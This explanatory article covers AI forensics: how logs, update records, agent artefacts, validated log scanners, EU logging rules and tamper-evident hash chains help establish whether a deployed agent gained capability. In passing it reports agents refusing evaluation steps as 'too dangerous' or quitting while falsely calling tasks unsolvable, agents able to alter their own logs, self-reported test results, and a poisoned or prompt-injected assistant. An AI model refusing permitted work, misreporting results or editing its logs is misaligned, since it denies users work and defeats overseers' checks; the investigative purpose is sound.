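# Using server logs and update records to test whether an AI system became more capable

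## What an investigator has to establish

After releasing an AI system, developers continue to replace the model, rewrite its instructions, give it new tools and alter the software that runs it. When the system starts doing something it did not do before, an investigator may need to establish whether it became more capable and, if so, which change was responsible. Most of the evidence comes from server logs, which are recorded automatically by the computers running the system, and update records, which list what developers changed and when.

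Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, to repair faults in its code. For months the agent fails to repair any fault that spans several files, but in the second week of June it starts to succeed. That same week, the model's provider releases a new version, an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions, an administrator allows it to run the company's tests, and the staff begin to write more detailed fault reports. Any one of these changes, a combination of them, or something else could explain the new repairs.

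Inquiries like this belong to AI forensics. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the field its first working definition, and the first question they listed was what sequence of events and conditions led to a failure. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) asked whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. Both papers start from something that went wrong, but an agent that repairs more faults has not failed, so the investigator first has to show that its abilities changed.

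In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) sorted forensic questions by whether established techniques can answer them. They judged that established techniques are enough to find out when abnormal behaviour first occurred, or whether somebody replaced the model during deployment, but that working out a model's capabilities from the model and its training files requires new techniques.

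### The parts of a deployed system

As Staeves and colleagues point out, the model behind ChatGPT or Claude sits inside a larger system that checks its inputs and processes its outputs, though users may think they are dealing with the model directly.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model itself. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model. An agent that has handled a million requests therefore normally runs on the same weights as on its first day, even if it seems to have picked things up along the way. (There are exceptions, since some systems do go on learning from the data they meet in operation.)

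Serving software loads the weights onto the provider's machines, breaks text into the units the model reads, picks each next unit from the model's probabilities, and decides which version of the model handles a request. A bug in this software can make a good model perform badly, and fixing the bug then looks like an improvement in the model.

The system prompt is the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An engineer can edit it in a minute. Deleting a line such as "ask before changing more than one file" might be enough to explain the June repairs. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model may write out before it answers, and raising it makes the model do more computation with the same weights.

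Tools are programs that the model can call. Staeves and colleagues describe tools ranging from simple data retrieval to changing files and handing part of a task to another AI system. Before June the agent could only guess whether a repair worked. Once it could run the tests, it could check the repair and try again. Memory consists of notes and documents that the software stores and gives back to the model in later sessions, and it can grow every day without a new release. The number of copies also matters, because ten copies of an unchanged agent can try ten repairs of the same fault, and a short script can keep whichever one passes.

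The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes a run: the system prompt, reasoning effort, sampling settings (which control how random the word choice is), tools, routing and memory.

Different people control these parts. In the example, the provider controls the weights and the serving software, the company controls the prompt, the tools and the number of copies, and the agent may write to its memory. An investigator also can't tell from a version name exactly what ran. The European Union's code for developers of the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats variants with different tools or safety measures as versions of the same model. So two witnesses can both truthfully say that "the same model" ran in May and June, even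 though the agent could run tests in only one of those months.

### Three kinds of change

A software update replaces code, weights or settings in a running system with a new version. The provider's June release is an example.

A design change is a decision to alter how developers build or train the system. For example, the provider may have decided in February to train its next model on faults that span several files. That decision would not have changed the running agent until an update put it into effect.

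An assembly action is a step that puts a running system together from its parts. For example, when a fault report arrives, the harness might start the agent and attach the test runner. A person, the deployment software or the agent itself can take such a step. "Assembly action" is only a working term, but investigators need a name for these steps because agents now go through many of them in a single run.

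Confusing a decision, an update and a step repeated in individual runs leads to wrong dates. The February decision came months before any effect. The administrator's change to the permissions was an update with a single date, while the harness attaches the test runner separately for each run and may leave it out of some. If the new repairs appear only in runs with the test runner attached, the provider's release is a poor explanation on its own.

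### Behaviour, capability, propensity and elicitation

Behaviour is what an observer saw the system do on the inputs it received. Capability is what the system can do under stated conditions when it is properly prompted and equipped and is trying. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could do several things. The distinction between capability and propensity is common in the field, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws it in much the same words.

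Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. For capability they used a standard formula from psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is a positive number that sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of success rises with ability, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty. With a set to 1, the chance is about 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty and about 88 per cent when it is two units above.

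A tendency can hurt, in either direction. An agent that is too cautious stops to ask about every file, and one that is too bold breaks something. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiplied a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak up to 1. The researchers tested this on six families of language models, pushing each model's tendencies in both directions and using questions easy enough that ability would not limit success. They could measure both the shift in tendency and its effect on success, and tendencies estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others. Answering multiple-choice questions about things like risk aversion is very different from working as an agent on a company's code. Still, the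 experiment is good evidence that success rates can change while ability stays the same.

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites an observation by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models that fail without tools often succeed under better conditions. The EU code likewise tells developers to look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower their capability estimates.

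In the June story, the agent's earlier failures are therefore weaker evidence about its abilities than its later success. An unaided repair shows that the agent can make that repair, at least sometimes and under those conditions, but it could have failed for months even if it had the ability.

### What "more capable" can mean

The statement that the agent became more capable covers three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

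One possible claim is that the new weights can do something the old ones could not, however well they were prompted and equipped with tools. To show this, an investigator needs both sets of weights, must run them with the same harness and settings, and must make a serious attempt to get the old set to succeed.

Another possible claim is that the whole system can do more, even though the weights may be identical. This claim is true if the agent with a test runner can finish repairs that the agent without one could not. To test it, the investigator compares May's complete system with June's on the same tasks. The investigator doesn't need access to the weights, provided somebody can still run the old system.

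The system may also just be doing more of what it could already do. The evidence for this may be in the old records, such as a few successful repairs from March that nobody noticed. It may also come from a replay, in which the investigator runs the preserved May version on recorded inputs and it makes the repair when told to go ahead.

If the ability came with the new weights, the provider's other customers probably have it too, but if it came with the test runner, the company can remove it in an afternoon.

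The boundaries between these claims are not sharp. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model acquires only through training. The EU code, however, lists fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, among the ways to elicit what a model can do. If the old model makes the repairs after an hour of fine-tuning, *The Master Key Hypothesis* would class the ability as absent before that hour, while an evaluator following the code could count the fine-tuning as ordinary elicitation. Either convention works, but an investigator should choose one before seeing the result.

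Capability is also a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it as the probability of success within a computing budget, with a lower threshold below which a task is practically impossible and a higher one above which success is reliable. An agent whose success rate on some kind of repair rises from 5 to 60 per cent could, in a sense, already do the repair, though nobody would have relied on it. In such cases, the two rates are more informative than a yes or no answer about whether the agent had the capability.

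### Rival explanations

Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, describe an invented case in which a medical system that decides whether patients need surgery suddenly starts deciding badly. Their investigator begins with competing hypotheses. One is that somebody replaced the model, and a download command in the system logs could reveal it. (The command would show that a replacement arrived, which is less than showing that it caused the bad decisions.) A sudden improvement calls for the same approach, with a somewhat different list:

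- Easier tasks. The staff now write better fault reports, or the faults happen to be simpler. Success rates alone cannot rule this out. Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the capability formula above, so tasks that are one unit easier raise the success rate exactly as much as an agent that is one unit abler.
- Changed scoring. Somebody loosened the definition of a finished repair, or fixed a checker that had been rejecting good ones. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that one failed test item may reflect ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer, and so counts as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.
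- Removed restrictions. A filter, a missing permission or a line in the system prompt had been stopping the agent.
- More attempts or computing time. An agent with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time.
- Outside help. A colleague put a hint in the fault report, the agent found a finished solution online, or another AI system did the difficult part.
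- Chance. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, so a few failures followed by a success may need no explanation at all.

Which of these would invalidate a claim depends on the claim. Easier tasks, changed scoring and chance undermine all three claims, because they can produce the new results with an unchanged agent. Extra computing time undermines the claim about the weights, but it may be what lets the whole system do more. A deleted instruction suggests that the agent is only doing more of what it could already do. The effect of outside help depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system. A second AI model that the harness calls in every run is arguably part of the system, while a helpful colleague is not.

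### Three levels of access

How much of this list an investigator can establish depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises the whole field by level of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights and training records, as the model's developer does. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, tool records and settings, but not the model's internals. Companies that run another firm's model usually have this level of access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common. An investigator with black-box access, typically an outside regulator, has only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside.

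Older papers use the same words differently. Schneider and Breitinger used "white-box access" to mean having the source code, and "grey-box access" to mean having a compiled model whose memory use an investigator could watch. The newer definitions fit a deployed agent better because they are based on who holds which records. They are still idealised, since an investigator may have the logs without the system prompts, or the weights without the training data.

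Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented assistant at a financial advice firm, which over several weeks begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Plausible causes include a model update, poisoned training data, a corrupted reference document, malicious instructions hidden in the input, and weak checks on the tool that carries out transactions. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that the corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the harmful pattern is systematic but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or its inputs, so its confidence is low. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these grades to their own scenario, and they acknowledge that nobody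 has yet evaluated their workflow across a set of real investigations. They also caution that white-box techniques can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it.

In the June case, the provider could compare the two sets of weights directly, though it might need the company's prompts and tools to recreate the repairs. The company could withdraw the test runner, restore the old prompt and search its logs for earlier successes, but it could test the weights only if the provider still offered the old version. An outsider could perhaps show that the agent's behaviour had changed, but would struggle to show more than that. A provider can update or retire a model without announcing it, so the system that made the June repairs may no longer exist when the outsider starts testing.

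## What logs and release records contain, and what they omit

A change to an AI system is usually recorded in several places, because developers write, package, release and activate it at different times and with different tools. Each kind of record is evidence on a fairly narrow question, and investigators make mistakes when they use it to answer a different one.

### Records of changes and records of runs

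Engineers usually keep source code in a version-control system, which stores every saved change, or commit, with its author, its date and the lines that differ. If the company in the June example keeps the agent's instructions there too, the investigator can compare the old and new wording. But a commit doesn't show whether or when the change reached users, because code can wait for weeks before anyone runs it, and some is never released.

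Build records list the commits and outside software that went into a package, and deployment records list which machines received it and when. An investigator needs both to work out when a change could first have had an effect. The answer is often a period of several days, because companies tend to try a new version on a few machines first.

A model registry is a catalogue of trained models. For each version, the developer records the files, the training run that produced it and often its test results. An investigator can use the registry to find which weights a version name referred to. A name such as "latest" can point to different weights from one week to the next, so the investigator needs the history of the name as well as what it points to now. In the June case, the registry belongs to the provider, and the company may have only the name.

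Feature flags are switches that alter a running program without a new release. The administrator could have used one to give the agent its test runner. Companies also use flags to run experiments that give some users the old version and others the new one, so two members of staff may have used different versions of the agent on the same afternoon. The record of assignments shows who got which. If the company's flag system stores only the current settings, the agent's behaviour can change on a day when neither the flag system nor the deployment records show a change.

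Training records hold the data, the settings and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). The provider could use them to check whether it trained the June model on faults that span several files. Evidence of such training would confirm the design change, but training a model on a skill doesn't guarantee that the model learns it.

The remaining records concern individual runs. Request logs typically have one entry for each call to the model, with the time, the model's name, the settings, the amount of text and sometimes the text itself. Investigators can use them to check whether the staff's fault reports became more detailed. A trace covers a whole run, so it can show how the agent reached a repair, for example by running the tests, reading two failures and correcting its own code. Memory files contain the agent's notes from earlier sessions, which can themselves give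 it new abilities, but often only the latest version of these files exists.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a similar list and add some less obvious items, including the documents a system searches for answers, the rules that route requests between models, and the contents of the processors' memory. They point out that usually no single investigator has all of these items.

These records document what people changed and what the agent did with the tasks it happened to receive, but none of them measures capability. If nobody asked the agent in April to repair a fault that spanned several files, the records from that month contain no evidence of whether it could have.

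### What one agent leaves on disk

Few researchers have examined the traces a real agent leaves behind. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines those left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. OpenClaw sends each request to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. These calls can run commands, control a web browser, send emails or edit files. When the model comes from an outside provider, OpenClaw's owner has grey-box access, meaning they can inspect only part of the system.

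The researchers worked on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could copy at any moment. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. Then they copied the whole disk, performed one action, copied the disk again and compared the two copies. The actions included installing the agent, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and starting sub-agents. Their software flagged every file that had been added, deleted, renamed or modified, or whose timestamps had changed, and they filtered out changes the operating system makes by itself. Because they knew what they had typed, they could check the recovered data against it. They produced a catalogue of the traces each action leaves, which investigators can use on a machine that nobody copied beforehand.

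Gruber and Hilgert sorted the artefacts (the files and entries that serve as evidence) into five groups:

- Reasoning and cognition: the text in which the model works out what to do, together with any recorded change of model.
- Identity and configuration: the settings file, the files that define the agent's persona and limits, its skills and its login credentials.
- Knowledge and recall: daily notes, a curated memory file, a profile of the user and a searchable index.
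- Communication: messages, attachments and the channels through which they arrived.
- Actions and effects: tool calls with their results, scheduled jobs and the runs of sub-agents.

The session transcript holds the most information and contributes to all five groups. Each tool call has an identifier that is repeated beside its result. For commands, the transcript may also include the running time and the exit code, which indicates success or failure. With such transcripts, the company in the June example could count how often its agent ran the tests and how often they passed.

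When the main agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels its instructions as coming from a user, even though the main agent wrote them. An investigator who relied on those labels would overcount the requests from people. The main agent's transcript records the call that started the sub-agent, so an investigator can correct the count by comparing the two transcripts.

#### Evidence that the agent's equipment changed

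OpenClaw keeps old copies of its settings, which is the most useful finding for an inquiry into new abilities. Each backup includes the time of the last change and the version of OpenClaw that made it. An investigator can estimate the settings in force at a given moment from the most recent backup dated before it. If one backup is dated 3 June and the next 11 June, the first is the best guide to a run on 8 June, and comparing the two shows what changed between them. Gruber and Hilgert call this reconstruction approximate.

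OpenClaw also records model changes. The settings and session index list the provider, model version and reasoning effort level, and the transcript records any change of model mid-session. These records show what the harness requested, so they would not reveal a change if a provider served different weights under the same name.

The runtime logs, which OpenClaw keeps separately from the transcripts, contained snapshots of the tools available to the model. The snapshots aren't explicitly linked to sessions, but they typically appear just after a run starts, so an investigator can often match them by time. If a test runner were missing from the snapshot on 9 June and present on 10 June, the investigator could date the administrator's change to within a day. Snapshots can also reveal tools that somebody has since removed. Gruber and Hilgert describe the snapshots as evidence of capability changes,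 but a longer list shows only that somebody attached more tools, not whether the agent could do more with them.

The session index sometimes contains another summary of the tools, which gives their names but omits their code and the full descriptions that the model received. If an engineer made the test runner faster and more accurate without renaming it, the summary would list the same name before and after the change.

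#### What OpenClaw does not keep

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old. Those logs contain the tool snapshots, so the most direct evidence of a change in the agent's tools is among the first to be deleted. The clean-up runs when the logging software starts and when somebody changes its settings, so installing an update and restarting the program could delete the record of the earlier version's tools. By contrast, deleting a conversation only renames its transcript and removes it from the index, so the text stays on the disk.

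OpenClaw also does not store the context as the model received it, the full text that the harness assembles for each request from instructions, memory, tool descriptions and earlier messages. An investigator can rebuild some of it. When the agent reads or edits a file with its tools, the transcript keeps the operation and its contents, which gives a rough history of the file. But if the user opens the same file in a text editor and adds a helpful instruction, the transcript does not record the edit. In long sessions, the harness also replaces earlier messages with a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened.

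Logs on the user's disk contain the model's reasoning only in the form that the provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries along with encrypted data that the user can't read. They found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comprehensive and useful. But they also cite research in which the written reasoning of reasoning models often omitted the cues that had shaped their answers, so even the full text might not explain a new behaviour. Comparisons between two periods carry a further risk, because an agent will look more thoughtful once its provider starts sending longer summaries, whether or not its reasoning has changed.

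Other systems may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their five groups with published findings on two other products, and all the AI-specific findings fitted into those groups. But for AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together, the groups for reasoning and actions were empty. This was partly because Walker and colleagues, who had examined AutoGen, were not looking for such evidence, and partly because AutoGen's developers had reportedly phased out its runtime logging. The AutoGen findings therefore can't be used to count tool calls before and after an update.

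In the same study, the researchers couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even after fixing everything they could control. When asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or edit a file of things it checks regularly. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same, but the agent's choice of tools and the notes it wrote varied. A new sequence of tool calls in June is therefore weak evidence of any change, unless the investigator has enough runs from both months to know how much the sequences varied anyway.

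Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. They did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test whether the evidence lasts over long periods. OpenClaw's code was changing quickly during their study, so investigators should check the file locations and the 24-hour limit against the version they are examining.

### Which evidence disappears first

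Investigators of ordinary computers often follow an order of volatility, which means that they collect whatever will vanish soonest before turning to things that will keep. The best-known version, an internet guideline called RFC 3227, starts with the processor and memory and ends with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems, with nine steps from the most to the least short-lived:

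1. Memory on the AI processors, which holds the model's intermediate calculations. The next request may overwrite it, and recovering it usually requires special preparation before the incident.
2. The assembled context. Unless the serving software logs it, it usually disappears with the request.
3. Requests, responses and tool calls in transit over the network, which only somebody who is already recording can capture.
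4. The working memory of the host computer, including the state of the harness. Investigators can copy it in principle, but their tools do not yet interpret AI software well.
5. Serving and inference logs. They are usually easy to collect, provided that somebody turned logging on.
6. The documents that the system searches, which change whenever somebody adds, removes or re-indexes one.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
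8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer produced the model.

Their rule is to collect the shortest-lived evidence within reach first, even if longer-lasting evidence would be more informative. In the June case, the company should export its request logs and traces before negotiating with the provider over the old weights.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out a mismatch between how long evidence lasts and who can get it. The items at the top of the list are often available only if somebody set up the recording in advance. The items at the bottom last longest and are often the most useful for identifying the cause, but they usually stay with the provider, so the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the first victim to obtain. The company in the June example has not been harmed, but it has the same problem getting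 evidence.

The order is a proposal, and the workflow built on it has not yet been tested on real investigations. OpenClaw departs from the order in one respect. Its register of sub-agent runs belongs with the saved traces in step 7, but by default OpenClaw may clear an entry an hour after creating it, well before the runtime logs in step 5 reach their 24-hour limit. An investigator should therefore check the system's retention settings and use the general order only where those are unknown.

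### A procedure for reading the logs

A busy agent can produce far more text than anyone can read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collected current practice into a procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They came from the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, the evaluation organisation METR and several other bodies. The steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate the scanner and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a simple word search to a language model that reads and classifies each transcript.

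In an evaluation that illustrates the steps, agents tried to solve 40 cybersecurity puzzles ten times each and scored lower than expected. The analysis was meant to find out whether something had spoiled the evaluation, which is close to the question of whether the June agent's earlier failures reflected its ability.

Preparing the database means putting the logs into one format and handling gaps. The researchers removed empty and incomplete runs. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an investigator comparing two periods should be more careful. If the old version crashed during difficult repairs, removing unfinished runs would remove many of its failures and hide an improvement in the new version.

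Dubois and colleagues insist on reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything. They recommend sampling across lengths and scores, and looking closely at runs that hit a limit and at suspiciously quick successes, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. In the puzzle transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed others because the models worded their refusals in varied ways that differed between generations. This is a serious weakness of word searches in an inquiry that spans an update, since the count of refusals could fall simply because the new model phrases them differently.

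The researchers then narrowed their broad question about the low scores to whether refusals were causing failures. They had a language model sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The model sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the transcript. Other scanners of this kind report things that are not in the text, so Dubois and colleagues advise requiring an explanation and a citation of the relevant passage. They also suggest splitting long transcripts into parts, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle.

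#### How to validate an automated reader

Validation means comparing the scanner's verdicts with correct answers on a sample. The sample should include passes, failures, every category and cases where the scanner was unsure. It should also include transcripts the scanner did not flag, to reveal what it misses. One careful person can supply the correct answers for objective matters, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For matters of judgement, Dubois and colleagues call for several people, who ideally don't know the scanner's verdicts or the result the researcher hopes for.

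A common summary of the comparison is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the scanner's detections that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real cases it finds. Suppose 60 transcripts contain a refusal, and the scanner flags 50 transcripts, 45 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.9, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.82, compared with an F1 of 1 for a perfect scanner.

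In a validation on 400 samples, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from other transcripts, and 99 per cent accuracy across the four categories. They name GPT-5 as the scanner model but give these scores for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them. A researcher on the project supplied the correct answers, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. The review also showed that the definitions missed agents that gave up while claiming the puzzle was unsolvable. The researchers widened the category of indirect refusal to include these agents and checked the scanner against the validation set again. A fresh sample would have been a stricter test, since they had used the first one to improve the definition.

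These scores apply to one behaviour in one kind of task, and a scanner for something subtler could do much worse. Dubois and colleagues also warn that changing the scanner's model means revalidating the whole arrangement, and that language models sometimes favour text from models similar to themselves. An investigator comparing May with June should therefore use the same version of the scanner for both months and validate it on transcripts from both, to avoid mistaking a change in the scanner for a change in the agent.

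With a validated scanner, the company could count how many of the agent's failures in May were refusals. If most were, it would be useful to address the refusals and rerun those tasks.

### Legal duties to keep logs

How much an investigator finds depends largely on which records the operator chose to keep, unless the law requires more. The European Union's AI Act requires more only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that repairs a company's own code would probably be outside both groups.

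According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This covers some of the changes that an investigator would want to date. But Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specifically require logs to include the model version, the system prompt or the available tools.

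According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that reproduces the Act, Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is far longer than OpenClaw's 24 hours, but an investigator who notices a gradual improvement after a year may find that the logs from before it began no longer exist.

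Neither duty applies yet. Most high-risk obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the sections containing Articles 12 and 19 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

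The amended Act also exempts many older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, they generally cover it only once it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other older systems, the duty to keep logs may begin only with the change being investigated. Articles 12 and 19 would then not have required the provider to keep logs of how the system behaved before that change.

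According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that replaced the model to see whether the problem went away, without keeping the old one, could destroy the baseline that everyone else needs.

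The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities of the alteration but does not expressly require their agreement. Because it refers to investigations that alter the system, it is unclear whether it also covers a routine update that arrives in the same week. Article 73 would not protect the evidence in the June case even if the agent were high-risk, because an agent that only becomes better at its work has not caused a serious incident.

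The postponement did not change Article 73's starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives as 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include most of the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. It is therefore doubtful that Article 73 can require much of anyone before December 2027.

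## Checking the records and putting the changes in order

Before using the June records to work out what changed first, an investigator needs to know how far to trust them. A survey of the field, *SoK Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* (2025), distinguishes between difficulties that arise from circumstances and procedure and those that somebody causes on purpose. When a system has improved, wrong clocks and missing entries will probably cause more trouble than forgery. The investigator still has to consider forgery, because the company and its provider may disagree about whose change produced the new repairs, and the agent may be able to write to its own logs.

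### How a log can reveal tampering

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. With a well-chosen function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash, or to recover the data from its hash.

A hash chain uses such a function to tie each log entry to all the entries before it:

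h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the hash stored beside entry i. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and someone edits entry 400 to hide a change to the system prompt. The hash beside entry 400 no longer matches the entry. Correcting it changes the input to hash 401, which changes the input to hash 402, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can recompute those 601 hashes in a fraction of a second, so the chain alone doesn't stop a forger. The chain exposes a forgery only if, before the edit, somebody else saved a hash from later in the chain. If the company had emailed the latest hash to its auditor every evening, the auditor's copies would no longer match the log.

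*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a stronger version for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted computer. The machine adds a code to each entry, computed from the current hash and a secret key. It then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. Somebody who takes over the machine on 10 June finds only the current key and can't work back to the keys from May, so they can't forge May's codes. The trusted computer has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every entry. The paper also suggests that machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter logs on several machines.

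They point out that cryptography can reveal that somebody deleted entries but can't stop them from doing it. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot overwrite what it has recorded, such as a write-once disk or paper. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

#### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain can require processing a large part of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. The paper's prototype, which used a type of Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

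To build a Merkle tree, the logging software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the calculation is:

- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry, h4 and h12. The investigator hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get the root, and compares this root with one saved earlier. A log with four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log with a million entries (slightly less than 2^20) needs about 20.

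Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of the certificates that prove websites' identity, so anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, with entries added only at the end. In one of its examples, a log grows from four entries to seven. The old root covers the left half of the new tree, so an auditor who kept it needs only one more hash, covering entries 5 to 7, to recompute the new root. If the company had saved a root on 31 May, it could confirm in July that nobody had since rewritten May's entries.

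This works only if people check. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log's operator can tamper unnoticed if they know that nobody will audit a particular entry or root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can show different people different versions of the log, each of which may be internally consistent. The people relying on the log can discover this by comparing the roots they received.

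### What an intact log leaves open

All of these methods protect an entry once it is written, but they don't make it true. If the harness copies the model's name from its settings file while the provider serves a different model, every entry will contain the wrong name, and the hash chain will preserve the mistake. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could submit garbage to their log, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine.

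A hash check can't detect an event that nobody logged, so the investigator needs a second record from another party to find missing entries. For example, if the provider billed the company for 4,200 calls on 10 June but the company's log contains 4,150, then either 50 calls are missing from the log or the two parties count calls differently.

#### Logs that the agent can write to

A log is weaker evidence if the system under investigation can write to it, because the system may have altered it. OpenClaw keeps most of its records in a folder in the user's home directory, where its own tools can reach them. According to Gruber and Hilgert, its owner can confine risky commands to an isolated environment. Without some such limit, the agent can probably alter its own transcripts. Even with no motive to hide anything, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete old logs because they are large.

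A hash chain offers limited protection if the agent fully controls the machine that stores it, because the agent also has the current key and could write false entries that pass every check from then on. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a reliable, permanent connection can avoid much of this problem by sending each new entry to a trusted computer immediately. The agent should not have permission to change the copies there.

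It also matters which program wrote an entry. If the agent writes "all tests passed" in its final message, that is the agent's own account. If the harness ran the tests and recorded their exit code, the investigator has a separate observation, provided that the agent could not alter the harness or the tests.

*Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) proposes a scoring system for judging how well evidence resists tampering. For an agent, a sensible starting point is to list which accounts could write to each file and check whether the agent's tools had access to any of those accounts at the time, since permissions may have been tightened later.

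### File digests, signed builds and version attestation

Hashes can also help check whether parts of the system changed. If the provider hashes its preserved weights from May and June and the digests match, the weights are identical, so new weights can't explain the repairs. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because altering one number among billions changes the digest as thoroughly as a complete retraining does, and saving the same numbers in a different file format can change it too.

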